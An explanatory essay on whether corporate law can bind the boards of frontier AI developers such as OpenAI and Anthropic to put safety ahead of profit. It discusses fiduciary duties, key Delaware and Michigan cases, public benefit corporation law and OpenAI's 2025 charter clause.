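# Can the boards of AI developers be legally bound to put safety before profit?

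## What do directors owe, and to whom?

Frontier AI developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their boards can decide when to release a model, how much to spend on testing it and whether to stop work on it. Directors normally answer to the company and its shareholders for these decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted clauses and control structures meant to make their boards give more weight to safety or to the interests of people outside the company. Whether such arrangements can bind anyone is mainly a question of US corporate law, especially that of Delaware, where most of the leading cases arise.

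### Companies, boards and duties

A company is a legal person, separate from the people who founded it or work for it. It owns property, signs contracts, borrows money and answers lawsuits in its own name. Shareholders put in money and receive shares, which usually carry a vote and a claim on any profit the company distributes. If the company fails, they normally lose no more than they paid for their shares, a rule called limited liability. Shareholders elect the directors but do not run the business themselves. The directors sit together as the board, which appoints the chief executive and makes or approves the largest decisions.

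A company's charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the founding document it files with the state. It sets out the classes of shares and the business the company may do, and it can add rules for directors. The Ford Motor Company's founding articles of 1903, which the Michigan Supreme Court quoted in *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919), gave the company's purpose as buying, making and selling automobiles and motors. The clause did not say whose benefit the company should be run for, and when a charter leaves that out, judges decide it.

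Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act loyally and carefully for someone else. In *Revlon, Inc. v. MacAndrews & Forbes Holdings, Inc.* (1986), the Delaware Supreme Court said directors owe duties of care and loyalty "to the corporation and its shareholders". Care means learning the relevant facts and considering them before deciding. Loyalty means deciding for the good of those to whom the director owes the duty. A director can be disloyal without taking any money personally, by using the company's money to serve somebody else.

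Judges rarely ask whether a board's decision was a good one. Under the business judgment rule, as the Delaware Court of Chancery set it out in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a court presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. It leaves the decision alone if any rational business purpose could explain it. A shareholder can rebut the presumption with evidence that most of the directors who approved the decision had a personal interest in it, did not inform themselves, or acted in bad faith. The directors must then prove that the decision was entirely fair. Delaware judges apply an intermediate test, enhanced scrutiny, to directors fending off a takeover, since they may be protecting their own jobs. These directors must show that they reasonably perceived a threat and that their response was proportionate.

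The business judgment rule protects both cautious and bold boards. Suppose a developer's directors read the test results for a new model, take advice and postpone the release by six months. A shareholder who sues over the delay will almost certainly lose. If the directors read the same results and release the model the next day, a shareholder who sues them for recklessness will probably lose too.

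### Whose interests count

The most quoted sentence on what directors owe comes from a Michigan case, not a Delaware one. In 1916 Henry Ford owned 58 per cent of the Ford Motor Company, and the brothers John and Horace Dodge owned a tenth. The company had just made about $60 million in a year and held nearly $54 million in cash and bonds. Henry Ford announced that the company would pay no more special dividends. It would roughly double its plant and cut the price of a car from $440 to $360, giving up at least $48 million on cars it could have sold at the old price. He said he wanted to employ more men and spread the benefits of the industrial system as widely as possible. The Dodges sued for a dividend and for an order to stop the expansion.

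The Michigan Supreme Court upheld the order to pay a dividend. It declared that a business corporation is run "primarily for the profit of the stockholders", and that directors may choose the means to that end but may not change the end. A company could build a hospital for its workers, because that was incidental to the business, but it could not adopt a general plan to benefit mankind at the shareholders' expense. The court refused to block the new factories, however, remarking that "the judges are not business experts" and that a business must often plan for a long future.

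The legal force of the famous sentence in Dodge v. Ford is debatable. Rhee (2023) calls it a gratuitous remark, and this view has some merit. Courts could already order a dividend when directors withheld profits arbitrarily, and the judges thought Ford's refusal looked arbitrary from the accounts alone.

A similar Delaware case is harder to dismiss. Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, ran most of its listings for free, and its two controlling shareholders, Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster, preferred it that way. eBay had acquired 28.4 per cent of the company in 2004 and later started a competing site. In January 2008 Newmark and Buckmaster, acting as directors, took three measures against eBay. They staggered the board elections so that eBay could no longer be sure of electing a director, and they issued new shares on terms that cut eBay's holding to 24.9 per cent. They also adopted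 a rights plan, or "poison pill", which would let shareholders buy new stock for almost nothing if eBay bought more shares or if an outsider reached 15 per cent. The court let the staggered board stand and rescinded the other two measures, according to *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* (2010), a summary by the law firm Potter Anderson.

Newmark and Buckmaster defended the pill as a way to protect the site's public-service culture after their deaths. The Court of Chancery accepted that they sincerely did not want craigslist to maximise shareholders' wealth, and the judge said he admired their wish to serve communities. But he held that concern for people other than stockholders "must lead at some point to value for stockholders", and the two men had made no serious attempt to prove that it did. They had chosen a for-profit corporation and taken eBay's money, and the judge wrote that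 the "Inc." in the company's name "has to mean at least" that directors promote its value for stockholders.

*eBay v. Newmark* probably doesn't quite settle that shareholder wealth is the only lawful objective of a for-profit corporation, though *The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark* (2017) reports that many commentators read it that way. The judge was applying enhanced scrutiny to a takeover defence, which puts the burden of proof on the directors. He also based his decision on findings that Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster had acted to punish eBay for competing with Craigslist, and that their poison pill would not have protected Craigslist's culture anyway. He observed that if the two men had been the only shareholders affected, nobody would have been there to object. eBay could object because it had bought into an ordinary company and expected a return, and anyone who buys shares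 in an AI developer with an ordinary charter is in the same position.

*Revlon* describes a situation in which directors cannot use even the indirect route to help outsiders. Revlon, a cosmetics company, was resisting a bid from Pantry Pride. The Delaware Supreme Court approved its early defences, including a poison pill that helped raise the bids from $42 a share to $58. After mounting those defences, the board decided to sell the company. It favoured another bidder, Forstmann Little, and gave it an option to buy two divisions for $525 million, which was $100 million to $175 million below the value that Revlon's own bankers had put on them. The board did this partly because Forstmann had promised to support the price of notes that Revlon had issued, whose holders were threatening to sue.

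The judges in *Revlon* held that the directors had breached their duty of loyalty. A board may consider other groups if there are "rationally related benefits accruing to the stockholders", but once the company is up for auction, the board must get the best price. On that reasoning, the directors of an AI developer with an ordinary Delaware charter could not choose a lower bidder in an auction for its promise of stricter safety testing. Miller (2023) finds the same idea in nineteenth-century English cases, which let directors look after customers and employees only to benefit stockholders. In *Hutton v. West Cork Railway* (1883), the court held that directors lost that permission once a company was winding up its business.

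### How far a profit rule stretches

None of this stops an ordinary board from spending heavily on safety. In *eBay* the Court of Chancery listed charitable gifts, higher wages and a particular corporate culture as spending that judges will not question under the business judgment rule, so long as the directors could rationally think it eventually helps stockholders. Directors of AI companies have a stronger case for safety spending, because a serious accident could bring lawsuits, drive away customers and staff, and lead a government to restrict the product. A board that honestly believes this can pay for outside testing, hold a model back for months or turn down a dangerous line of business without having to prove that the financial benefit will exceed the cost.

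A board does have to be willing to state how its safety spending serves the company's commercial interests. Roe (2021) argues that Henry Ford had commercial reasons for the policy challenged in *Dodge v. Ford*. The company was earning monopoly profits, needed cash for the River Rouge factory, and had to keep its workers and customers on side. Saying so in court would have damaged the brand with both groups, so Ford publicly defended the policy as generosity, and the judges held that against him. Two AI boards could spend the same sum on the same tests and be in quite different legal positions if the minutes of one recorded a concern about liability and lost customers, while those of the other recorded that humanity mattered more than the shareholders.

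The dispute, then, is over precautions that directors can't honestly justify as adding to the company's value. In these cases, the directors believe that a precaution will cost shareholders more than it will ever return to them, but that people outside the company need it.

### Britain and the constituency statutes

Section 172 of the UK's *Companies Act 2006* requires a director to act in the way he or she believes in good faith is most likely to promote the company's success "for the benefit of its members as a whole". In most companies, the members are the shareholders. The director must also have regard to long-term consequences, employees, suppliers and customers, the community and the environment, the company's reputation for high standards of conduct, and fairness between members. The Act's official explanatory notes call this principle "enlightened shareholder value" and add that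 the list is not exhaustive.

This goes further than Delaware law, because the director must consider the listed matters. But the goal is still to benefit the members, and GC100's *Guidance on Directors' Duties* (2018), written for UK directors, presents attention to employees and customers as good business sense. The list also gives the people on it no right to sue. As Southgate points out in *Company law and corporate governance*, directors owe these duties to the company, and the right to sue a director who breaches them belongs to the company.

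Under section 172(2), if a company's purposes include something other than the benefit of its members, its directors must work to achieve those purposes. A UK company could therefore, in principle, change what its directors must aim at by writing a safety purpose into its constitution. However, the subsection does not rank purposes, so a company with both a safety purpose and a profit purpose would still have to decide which takes priority when they conflict.

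Most American states took a different route and passed constituency statutes, which usually provide that a board "may" consider the effects of its actions on employees, customers, suppliers or communities. Gavis, in *Constituency Statutes*, gives Pennsylvania's law as an example of this permissive form. Standley, in volume 4 of the *Elon Law Review*, dates the first such statute to Pennsylvania in 1983 and counts twenty-nine states with one by 1999 and forty-one when the article appeared. Legislatures passed many of them in packages meant to deter hostile takeovers.

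Constituency statutes generally say that directors "may" consider interests other than those of shareholders. *Constituency Statutes*, an article by the firm Robins Kaplan on JD Supra, says that none of these laws lets a neglected employee or supplier enforce it, and that their only use is to defend directors sued by shareholders. It adds that the statutes have rarely come up in litigation, and that directors hesitate to use this defense because they fear the share price will fall if they suggest shareholders do not come first. Foley & Lardner, a law firm, describes the statutes more broadly as ones that "allow, or even require" boards to consider other interests, so some may be mandatory. Even a duty to consider the public's interests, however, leaves directors free to decide against them.

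Permission of this kind may also do harm, because a director who can justify a decision by pointing to any of half a dozen groups is hard to hold to account on behalf of any of them. The open casebook on H2O, a platform for free law textbooks, includes a question for students about whether Iowa's statute is more likely to help benevolent managers protect vulnerable people or greedy managers protect themselves. In any case, Delaware, where most corporations are incorporated, has no constituency statute.

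### Permission, balancing and priority

People tend to use "putting safety first" for three different rules. A permission lets directors consider safety or disregard it. A balancing duty requires them to weigh safety against profit without ranking one above the other. Directors of a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit, have this type of duty. A priority duty requires directors to put safety, or the interests of outsiders, ahead of profit when they conflict.

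An invented case shows how far apart the rules are. A developer is about to release a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster costing $1 trillion. A delay for further work would cut the chance to 1 in 10,000. The company can lose at most $100 billion, because that is all it is worth; limited liability protects the shareholders' other property, and the rest of the damage falls on outsiders. The delay removes 9 chances in 10,000, so its expected benefits are:

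- for society as a whole, 0.0009 × $1 trillion = $900 million
- for the company, 0.0009 × $100 billion = $90 million

The right decision now depends on what the delay costs the company and on which rule the directors follow.

| Cost of delay | Profit rule | Balancing rule that counts all harm equally | Strict priority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | Delay | Delay | Delay |
| $500 million | Release | Delay | Delay |
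| $2 billion | Release | Release | Delay |

If the delay costs $50 million, directors need no special duty to wait, because waiting saves the company more than it costs. If it costs $500 million, waiting leaves shareholders with a net loss of $410 million and society with a net gain of $400 million. A rule that permits directors to put safety first would allow either choice. Delaware's version is narrower, because the directors would need an honest belief that the delay was worth more to the company than $90 million, perhaps because a disaster would also ruin the market for its later products. Judges would not recalculate that value themselves. But if the minutes recorded that the company's whole benefit was $90 million and that the board was waiting for the public's sake, a shareholder could cite *Dodge* and *eBay* against the board.

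The balancing column counts a dollar lost by an outsider the same as a dollar lost by a shareholder, but a real balancing duty need not do so. Of the $900 million saving, $810 million goes to outsiders. A director who gives outsiders' losses half the weight of shareholders' losses values the delay at $90 million plus $405 million, or $495 million, and releases the model. A director who gives them a weight of 0.6 values it at $576 million and waits. Both directors have balanced the interests, and where no statute or charter fixes the weights, it would be very hard to show that either had broken the duty.

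At $2 billion, only strict priority leads to delay, and here it looks least attractive. If the $2 billion is a real loss rather than sales that move to a competitor, waiting costs society $1.1 billion more than it saves. A strict rule also has no natural stopping point. Once the risk is down to 1 in 10,000, another delay might cut it to 1 in 100,000. The rule would require that delay and each one after it, so the company would never release anything. A usable priority duty therefore needs a threshold, such as a level of risk above which directors may not approve a release, however profitable, and below which they use ordinary business judgment.

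The case for priority is that directors will never have figures this reliable. The people estimating the chance of disaster work for the company that wants to release, and a small error could reverse the decision. If the true chance before the delay is 1 in 300, the delay is worth about $3.2 billion to society, more than its $2 billion cost. Many people would also refuse to accept deaths in exchange for any amount of revenue. Someone who trusts the board's estimates will probably still prefer balancing, but an expected bias towards release is a reason to want a fixed limit.

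### Whether a duty binds

Whether directors are under a real obligation depends on what the duty requires, to whom they owe it, who can enforce it, what the sanction is for breaching it, and who can change it.

The most important features of a duty's content are whether directors must do something or only may, and whether the text specifies what they should do when safety and profit conflict. Directors can owe a duty to someone other than the people it mentions. In Britain, section 172 mentions employees and communities, but directors owe the duty to the company. Enforcement depends on standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim. In all three American cases, the challenger had money at stake. The Dodge brothers and eBay were shareholders, and Pantry Pride was a bidder. A member of the public worried about a dangerous product would have had no comparable way to bring a challenge.

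The courts in those cases ordered a company to pay a dividend, blocked a sale agreement, and rescinded a poison pill and a share issue. Directors might also have to pay personally, but companies can shield them in several ways.

Craigslist also illustrates who can change the rules. On 1 January 2008 Newmark and Buckmaster signed two consents, one as directors and one as majority shareholders, and the company had a new charter the next day. eBay had held a contractual right to veto charter amendments that would harm it, but lost that right under its own agreement when it began to compete with craigslist.

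## Does a public benefit corporation have to put safety first?

eBay could object to the way Newmark and Buckmaster ran craigslist because it had bought shares in an ordinary company. Since August 2013, founders in Delaware have had an alternative, the public benefit corporation (PBC), whose directors must weigh a public benefit against the shareholders' return. Anthropic is a Delaware PBC, and OpenAI has converted into one, as the Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026* (2026) reports. The form does not oblige the directors of either company to put safety first. They have to weigh it, and judges will rarely question how they did so.

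### What the directors weigh

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, sections 361 to 368, sets the rules for these companies. Section 362 defines a public benefit corporation (PBC) as a for-profit corporation that is meant to produce a public benefit and to operate "in a responsible and sustainable manner". Its charter must state that it is a PBC and name at least one specific public benefit. A public benefit is a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on people or interests other than the stockholders, so preventing AI accidents would qualify.

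A company's founders choose its public benefit and how precisely to word it. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A director could cite those words to justify holding back a dangerous model, or to justify releasing one that might speed up medical research. If another developer named wide access to advanced AI as its benefit, that wording would usually favour release.

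Under section 365(a), the board "shall" run the company in a way that balances the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the benefit named in the charter. People whom a dangerous model could hurt count as materially affected, even if the charter doesn't mention safety. The word "shall" makes this section stricter than most constituency statutes, and a PBC board that never considered outsiders would be in breach.

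Directors of a public benefit corporation only have to balance competing interests, and the law doesn't set weights or an order of priority for them. A charter can try to add a ranking, as OpenAI's does for safety and security decisions.

A PBC's stock certificates must state conspicuously that it is a PBC, and a private PBC whose name does not reveal its status must disclose it to buyers of new shares. Because investors get this warning, a shareholder who later complains that the directors spent money on people other than shareholders has a much weaker grievance than eBay had.

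### When judges accept the balance

Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (Dammann, 2024) gives the example of a PBC whose charter promises economic development in a particular city. If the company does nothing for the city, the city can't sue. The same applies to humanity, the beneficiary in Anthropic's charter.

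The rest of section 365(b) protects directors from shareholders through what lawyers call a safe harbour. A director who balances the interests will be "deemed to satisfy" all fiduciary duties to the company and its stockholders if the decision is informed, disinterested and not so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it.

Judges had little occasion to interpret these words until July 2026. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026) notes that there was almost no case law before then on what PBC directors owe stockholders when control of the company is sold. The case decided that month concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. It needed at least $17 million in cash by 31 January 2025 to comply with its loan agreements. Two funds that had already lent it nearly $109 million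 offered $20 million more. In return, they could convert their old loans into shares at a price that ended up at $2.25, compared with $15.50 in the last funding round, in 2021. Their combined stake would rise from about 25 per cent to nearly 85 per cent.

Three independent directors formed a committee, hired a financial adviser to look for a deal that would dilute the other shareholders less, and approved the funds' offer. Holders of more than half the stock had written to object and ask for a vote, but never got one. Some of them sued, arguing that the committee should have searched harder for a better deal.

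In an ordinary company, the plaintiffs' strongest authority would have been *Revlon*, which requires directors to get the best price when control changes hands. But Vice Chancellor Cook held in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026) that this duty does not bind the directors of a PBC, since a board that must maximise the price cannot also balance it against other interests. He left open whether judges should still apply enhanced scrutiny to such a sale and check that the balance was reasonable. He dismissed the suit without a trial because the plaintiffs had not alleged enough to defeat the safe harbour.

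His reading of the safe harbour would matter a great deal in a dispute over AI safety. He took "informed" to cover all three interests in section 365(a), so directors who had studied only the revenue forecasts could not count on protection. He read the requirement of sound judgment far more leniently, treating it as the old test for corporate waste. For directors to fail that test, the company "would literally have to get nothing whatsoever for what it gave".

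The plaintiffs had complained only about the price. When they later argued in a brief that the committee had done no balancing, Cook refused to let them add the point. He also noted that they had never used their right to inspect the company's books and records. A shareholder who thinks a board ignored safety would have to start by inspecting the minutes and the papers the directors received.

It isn't clear how much a plaintiff would have to prove with those papers. Cook wrote that a plaintiff must show a failure to become informed "as to the three interests", and a defendant could argue that this means a failure on all three. The better reading is probably that a failure on one is enough, because a board cannot balance an interest it knows nothing about. No court appears to have found that PBC directors breached the balancing duty, so none has had to settle the point.

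### The release decision again

In the earlier example, delaying a risky model cost the developer $500 million. On balance, the delay left shareholders $410 million worse off but spared outsiders $810 million in expected losses. Directors of an ordinary company could not safely record in their minutes that they had waited for the public's sake, but PBC directors could. They would be safe because they know what the delay costs shareholders and what it spares everyone else, they gain nothing personally by waiting, and plenty of sensible people would do the same. They would very likely be safe even if the delay cost $2 billion. On the board's own figures, that delay would cost society more than it saved, but a sensible person could distrust the figures and still choose to wait.

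Now suppose the board releases the model. The directors read the same test results, take advice on what a disaster would do to the public, discuss the benefit in the charter, and decide that $500 million of revenue matters more, perhaps because it would pay for further research. If none of them has a conflict of interest, section 365(b) protects this decision too. A shareholder could argue that no person of sound judgment would accept such a risk to other people for $500 million. That argument gets stronger as the risk rises, but it is unlikely to succeed because Cook equates bad judgment with waste. The test for waste compares what the company gave with what it got, and doesn't count harm to outsiders.

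A board that releases could lose its protection in a few situations:

- The directors never asked what the model might do to people outside the company.
- Managers had test results that the directors could easily have obtained, and the directors did not look at them.
- A director owned a business that stood to profit from early access to the model.

Under section 365(c), owning shares in the developer would not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, unless it would do so in an ordinary company. A director with 1 per cent of the developer would gain $4.1 million if it released the model, while outsiders would bear an extra expected loss of $810 million, yet that director could still count as disinterested. Losing the safe harbour would not prove a breach of duty, and the shareholder would still have to win under the usual rules for judging directors.

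### Who can sue, and what they can learn

Section 367 restricts suits over the balance to shareholders with a substantial stake. On the day they sue, the plaintiffs must own at least 2 per cent of the company's outstanding shares, alone or together. If the shares trade on a national exchange, $2 million worth is enough when that is less than 2 per cent. The two limits are equal for a company worth $100 million, and above that size they move apart very quickly. If every share has the same value, the plaintiffs need the following stakes:

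| Value of the company | Stake needed if private | Stake needed if listed |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| $100 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| $100 billion | $2 billion | $2 million |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $2 million |

So in a private developer worth $1 trillion, almost nobody could sue except founders, large funds and corporate partners, who have the most to gain from a profitable release. New share issues shrink the group further. If the company issues two new shares to other people for every three already outstanding, a holder with 3 per cent drops to 1.8 per cent and can then sue only together with other shareholders.

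A stock market listing would make the shareholding threshold much easier to meet, because $2 million of stock would be enough. That is 0.0002 per cent of a $1 trillion company, and many pension funds, or a few dozen employees acting together, could reach it. But section 367 leaves in place the normal conditions for a derivative suit, a suit brought on the company's behalf. One of these is that the plaintiff must have held shares when the directors took the decision, or have inherited them, so campaigners could not buy shares after a reckless release in order to sue over it.

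Even shareholders who qualify to sue may gain little by it. Dammann observes that shareholders often lose no money when a company neglects its public benefit, so they may have no damages to claim. Section 365(c) also makes it harder to recover money from directors personally.

Shareholders learn about the board's performance mainly from a statement that section 366 requires at least once every two years. It must set out:

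- the board's objectives for promoting the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects
- the standards the board uses to measure progress
- factual information, based on those standards, about how far the company met its objectives
- an assessment of its success.

The board chooses the objectives and the standards and then assesses itself against them. The charter or bylaws may require the company to issue statements more often than every two years, publish them or use an outside certifier, but the statute does not. A developer could tell its shareholders that it had met the safety goals its board chose, and the public might never see the statement.

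### The model legislation

Many other states have based their laws on the Model Benefit Corporation Legislation. According to Brakman Reiser's *A Tall Order* (2026), this version of the benefit corporation was developed by B Lab, a nonprofit that also certifies companies as "B Corps". The certificate is private and separate from the legal form, so a company can have either without the other.

The model legislation requires more than Delaware law does. Every company that adopts the form must pursue a general public benefit, defined as a material positive impact on society and the environment taken as a whole. A developer could add specific benefits but could not substitute them for the general one. Directors must consider the effects of their decisions on employees, customers, communities and the environment as well as on shareholders. They need not give any of these priority unless the company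 has stated in its articles (the equivalent of a charter) that it intends to. The model's default is therefore no stricter about safety than Delaware's, but it expressly allows a company to rank its purposes.

The model also creates a lawsuit, called a benefit enforcement proceeding, for claims that a company has failed to pursue its public benefit or that its directors have neglected their duty to consider others. The company can bring one, as can a director, holders of 2 per cent of a class of shares, owners of 5 per cent of a parent company, and anyone else named in the articles or bylaws. A developer in a state with this rule could therefore name a safety organisation and let it sue. The plaintiff could ask for an order but not for damages, since the model rules out monetary liability for failing to create the benefit.

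| | Delaware PBC | Model legislation |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | At least one specific benefit | General public benefit, with specific ones optional |
| Directors' duty | Balance three interests | Consider a list of groups and factors |
| Ranking of interests | None in the statute | None, unless the articles state one |
| Report | Every two years, to stockholders | Every year, to the public, using a third-party standard |
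| Possible plaintiffs | Stockholders above the threshold | The company, directors, larger shareholders and anyone the articles or bylaws name |

The Arizona Legislature's *Preparation of annual benefit report*, an example of the stricter kind of reporting rule, requires a benefit corporation to describe each year how it pursued general public benefit, how much it created, and what got in the way. The corporation must also explain how it chose the outside standard it used for the report.

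Stricter statutory wording has not always made companies behave better. Murray (2015), in *An Early Report on Benefits Reports*, collected reports from early benefit corporations and found that fewer than one in ten had complied with the reporting rules. A small business that skips an annual report is not much like a frontier AI developer, which journalists and regulators watch closely, but the finding is a reason to doubt that companies will report simply because a statute requires it.

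### What researchers have found

Nobody knows how many PBCs there are. The Grunin Center at New York University's law school could verify public data in 13 jurisdictions, where it confirmed close to 7,000 benefit corporations, including more than 3,000 in Colorado and more than 2,000 in New York. These figures overstate the number in business, since only about 1,000 of the Colorado companies were in good standing in April 2026. The researchers expect Delaware to have one of the largest groups, but they could not find a public list for the state.

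Listed companies are easier to study because they file their charters with the federal securities regulator. Dammann found nineteen PBCs that had traded publicly by the end of 2023, all of them in Delaware, and compared their charters with those of 340 ordinary Delaware companies of similar size and time on the market. If PBCs were seriously trying to bind themselves, their charters ought to look different. Mostly they did not:

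- None of the nineteen made it easier for shareholders to sue over the public benefit, and their charters restricted shareholder suits about as much as ordinary ones did.
- Only four required more than a simple majority vote to give up PBC status, although thirteen of the other fifteen used such a requirement to protect other parts of the charter.
- Nine had several classes of shares with different voting rights, which usually keep founders in control.
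- Twelve had a certificate from B Lab, either directly or through a subsidiary.

Dammann reads this more hopefully than my account suggests. Sixteen of the nineteen companies used at least one device that could signal commitment, and companies whose law firms had more experience with listed PBCs adopted more of the protective clauses.

Dammann concludes that companies are still experimenting and that legislators should wait before tightening the rules. This argument is weakest on how much founder control and B Lab certification achieve. Dammann accepts that founder control protects the public benefit only while the founders support it, and a B Lab certificate describes a company's past record.

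Investors do not seem to mind the PBC form. *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon, 2021) found that venture capital investors increasingly accept PBCs as companies that can earn an adequate return, though it also argues that PBC status may be secondary in their decisions. Their acceptance is encouraging for a developer that needs to raise billions, but they may be relaxed about the balancing duty because they expect it to change very little. The Conference Board's *Organizational Characteristics of US Benefit Corporations* (2020) similarly found that the form serves a subset of firms and falls short of its promise to transform business. Charters, reports and funding rounds are indirect evidence of how PBC boards behave. A direct test would compare what PBC boards and ordinary boards do when profit and the public interest conflict, but board minutes are rarely public.

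### Latitude without accountability

The best argument for the form is that it protects directors who already want to be careful. They can give their real reasons for a costly delay instead of inventing a commercial one. Wachtell Lipton (2026), a law firm that often advises boards on takeovers, takes *Drakes Landing* to mean that PBC directors "can and must" balance the other interests when they sell control. The board of an AI developer could therefore accept a lower bid from a company that promised stricter safety testing, which *Revlon* would forbid in the auction of an ordinary corporation. A board fighting off a hostile bidder could also defend the company's safety mission as a purpose in its own right, which Newmark and Buckmaster could not do for craigslist's culture. Judges might still ask whether the board's defence against the bid was reasonable.

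The duty may also improve decisions that never reach a court. *A Strong First Step* (2026) argues that boards that take balancing seriously will consider all the costs and benefits of a decision, not only its effect on profit. Cook's reading of "informed" supports this because it gives directors a legal reason to ask for evidence about harm to outsiders. The biennial statement gives them another reason, since they must set objectives and report on them.

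All of this depends on directors wanting to use the freedom. A board that cares mostly about revenue gets the same protection, provided it reviews the relevant information first. MPower's directors used the flexibility to approve a deal that left two lenders with most of the company, and they did not have to show that students gained anything from it. Directors of ordinary corporations at least answer to shareholders for a measurable result, whereas PBC directors can justify falling short on either financial returns or public benefit by citing the other.

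Anthropic has accepted much of this criticism. When it announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect some of its directors, it said that PBC status gives the board "legal latitude" to weigh harm to outsiders when deciding whether to deploy a system. But it added that this status does not make directors "directly accountable to other stakeholders" or align their incentives with the public's interests. Only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. Anthropic set up the trust because it did not think latitude alone would be enough.

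## Can a company's founding documents rank safety above profit?

Founders who want to require directors to put other goals ahead of profit, rather than just allow it, can write that ranking into the company's governing documents. OpenAI has done so twice. From 2019 to 2025, the contract governing its for-profit arm ranked the mission above profit in every decision. Since October 2025, the charter of OpenAI Group PBC has required directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests, but only on safety and security issues. Delaware law plainly allowed the 2019 contract. The 2025 clause is probably valid too, though no court appears to have ruled on it, and its scope is unclear.

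### OpenAI's structure before 2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation, which has no shareholders. In a 2017 interview quoted in The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*, co-founder Sam Altman said "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". By 2019 OpenAI needed more money than it could raise as a nonprofit, so it set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment. The subsidiary was first a limited partnership and later a limited liability company (LLC).

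An LLC has members instead of shareholders, and a contract among them, the operating agreement, serves most of the functions of a corporation's charter. The nonprofit owned a management company, OpenAI GP LLC, which ran the for-profit business. The nonprofit's board therefore had authority over everything OpenAI did. It used this authority in November 2023 to dismiss Altman, who returned as chief executive within days.

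Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition of lawyers, AI policy groups and a former OpenAI employee, quoted OpenAI's operating agreement in a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under the agreement, the company's duty to its mission and the principles of the OpenAI Charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The mission was to ensure that safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work at least as well as people, is developed and benefits all of humanity. The Charter is a policy statement, not a certificate of incorporation. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, another developer that takes safety seriously and comes close to AGI first.

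Delaware allows this because it treats an LLC largely as a contract. Managers owe fiduciary duties by default, but Delaware's Limited Liability Company Act lets the operating agreement expand, restrict or eliminate them. The agreement cannot remove the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, which stops one party from exploiting gaps in the contract to cheat another. Investors accept the terms when they join, so they can't later claim they expected something else. If the Dodge brothers had signed an operating agreement like OpenAI's, they would have had little basis to sue Henry Ford for cutting car prices to benefit the public.

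Corporations have less freedom than LLCs. Section 102(b)(1) of Delaware's corporate code lets a charter define and limit directors' powers, but not in ways contrary to state law. A charter cannot simply abolish the duty of loyalty, as an LLC's operating agreement can.

It is hard to tell how much the LLC's ranking affected OpenAI's decisions. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence of the nonprofit "ever imposing its values on the for-profit". His claim is probably too strong, given Altman's dismissal. But OpenAI never made the full operating agreement public, and outsiders had no way to check how often the mission had come before profit.

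### From every decision to some decisions

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the LLC into a public benefit corporation that would run the business. The nonprofit would become a separate charity working on health care, education and science. In May 2025 OpenAI changed the plan and said the nonprofit would stay in control. It still wanted to replace the LLC, which capped investors' profits, with what it called "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock".

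Not For Private Gain objected that nonprofit control would not be enough. PBC directors owe a balancing duty even if a nonprofit appoints them. If the nonprofit fired them for favouring profit, their successors would owe the same duty and might reach the same decision. The coalition asked for a charter that ranked the mission above every other interest. In response to a petition from civic groups that month, OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that the critics had "serious misconceptions" and that the nonprofit would continue to oversee and control the business.

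The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, and each could have opposed OpenAI's conversion. They agreed not to in return for commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI is dated 27 October 2025, and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a Statement of No Objection on similar terms the next day.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with the old structure and with the plan of December 2024. On the points that matter most here, the changes were as follows:

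| | 2019–2025 | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the mission outranks profit | Always | Never | On safety and security issues |
| Nonprofit's control of the business | Full management control | A minority shareholder's powers | Appoints directors and approves safety and security decisions |
| OpenAI Charter | Ranked above profit in the operating agreement | Not mentioned | The PBC adopts its principles, but its own charter does not include them |

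The coalition called this a substantial improvement on the original plan but still thought the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Both judgments are reasonable. OpenAI might have been left with only a balancing duty if the attorneys general had not intervened, but it still lost its priority duty for all but one class of decisions.

### What the clause requires

Under paragraph 8 of the California memorandum, the charter of OpenAI Group PBC must require the board "to consider only the Mission" on safety and security issues related to OpenAI, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The rule also applies to members of the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee when they act in that role. Not For Private Gain quotes the same wording from paragraph 6 of the Delaware statement and cites Article III of the charter for the clause itself.

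OpenAI's clause bars directors from considering shareholders' profit at all, whereas an ordinary priority rule would let them consider both safety and profit but require them to put one first. Directors who expect a delay to cost shareholders $2 billion must decide as if it would cost shareholders nothing. They also can't defend a decision, as directors of other PBCs can, by saying that they considered the public and decided that the revenue mattered more.

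However, the clause puts the mission first, not safety. In the earlier example, delaying the model spared outsiders $810 million in expected losses. Directors who cared only about humanity would have to weigh that against the good the model could do in the same period. If patients, researchers and other users would lose $1 billion by waiting, the directors could release the model and still obey the clause. A rule that set a maximum level of risk would stop them from releasing a model that exceeded it, whatever the benefits.

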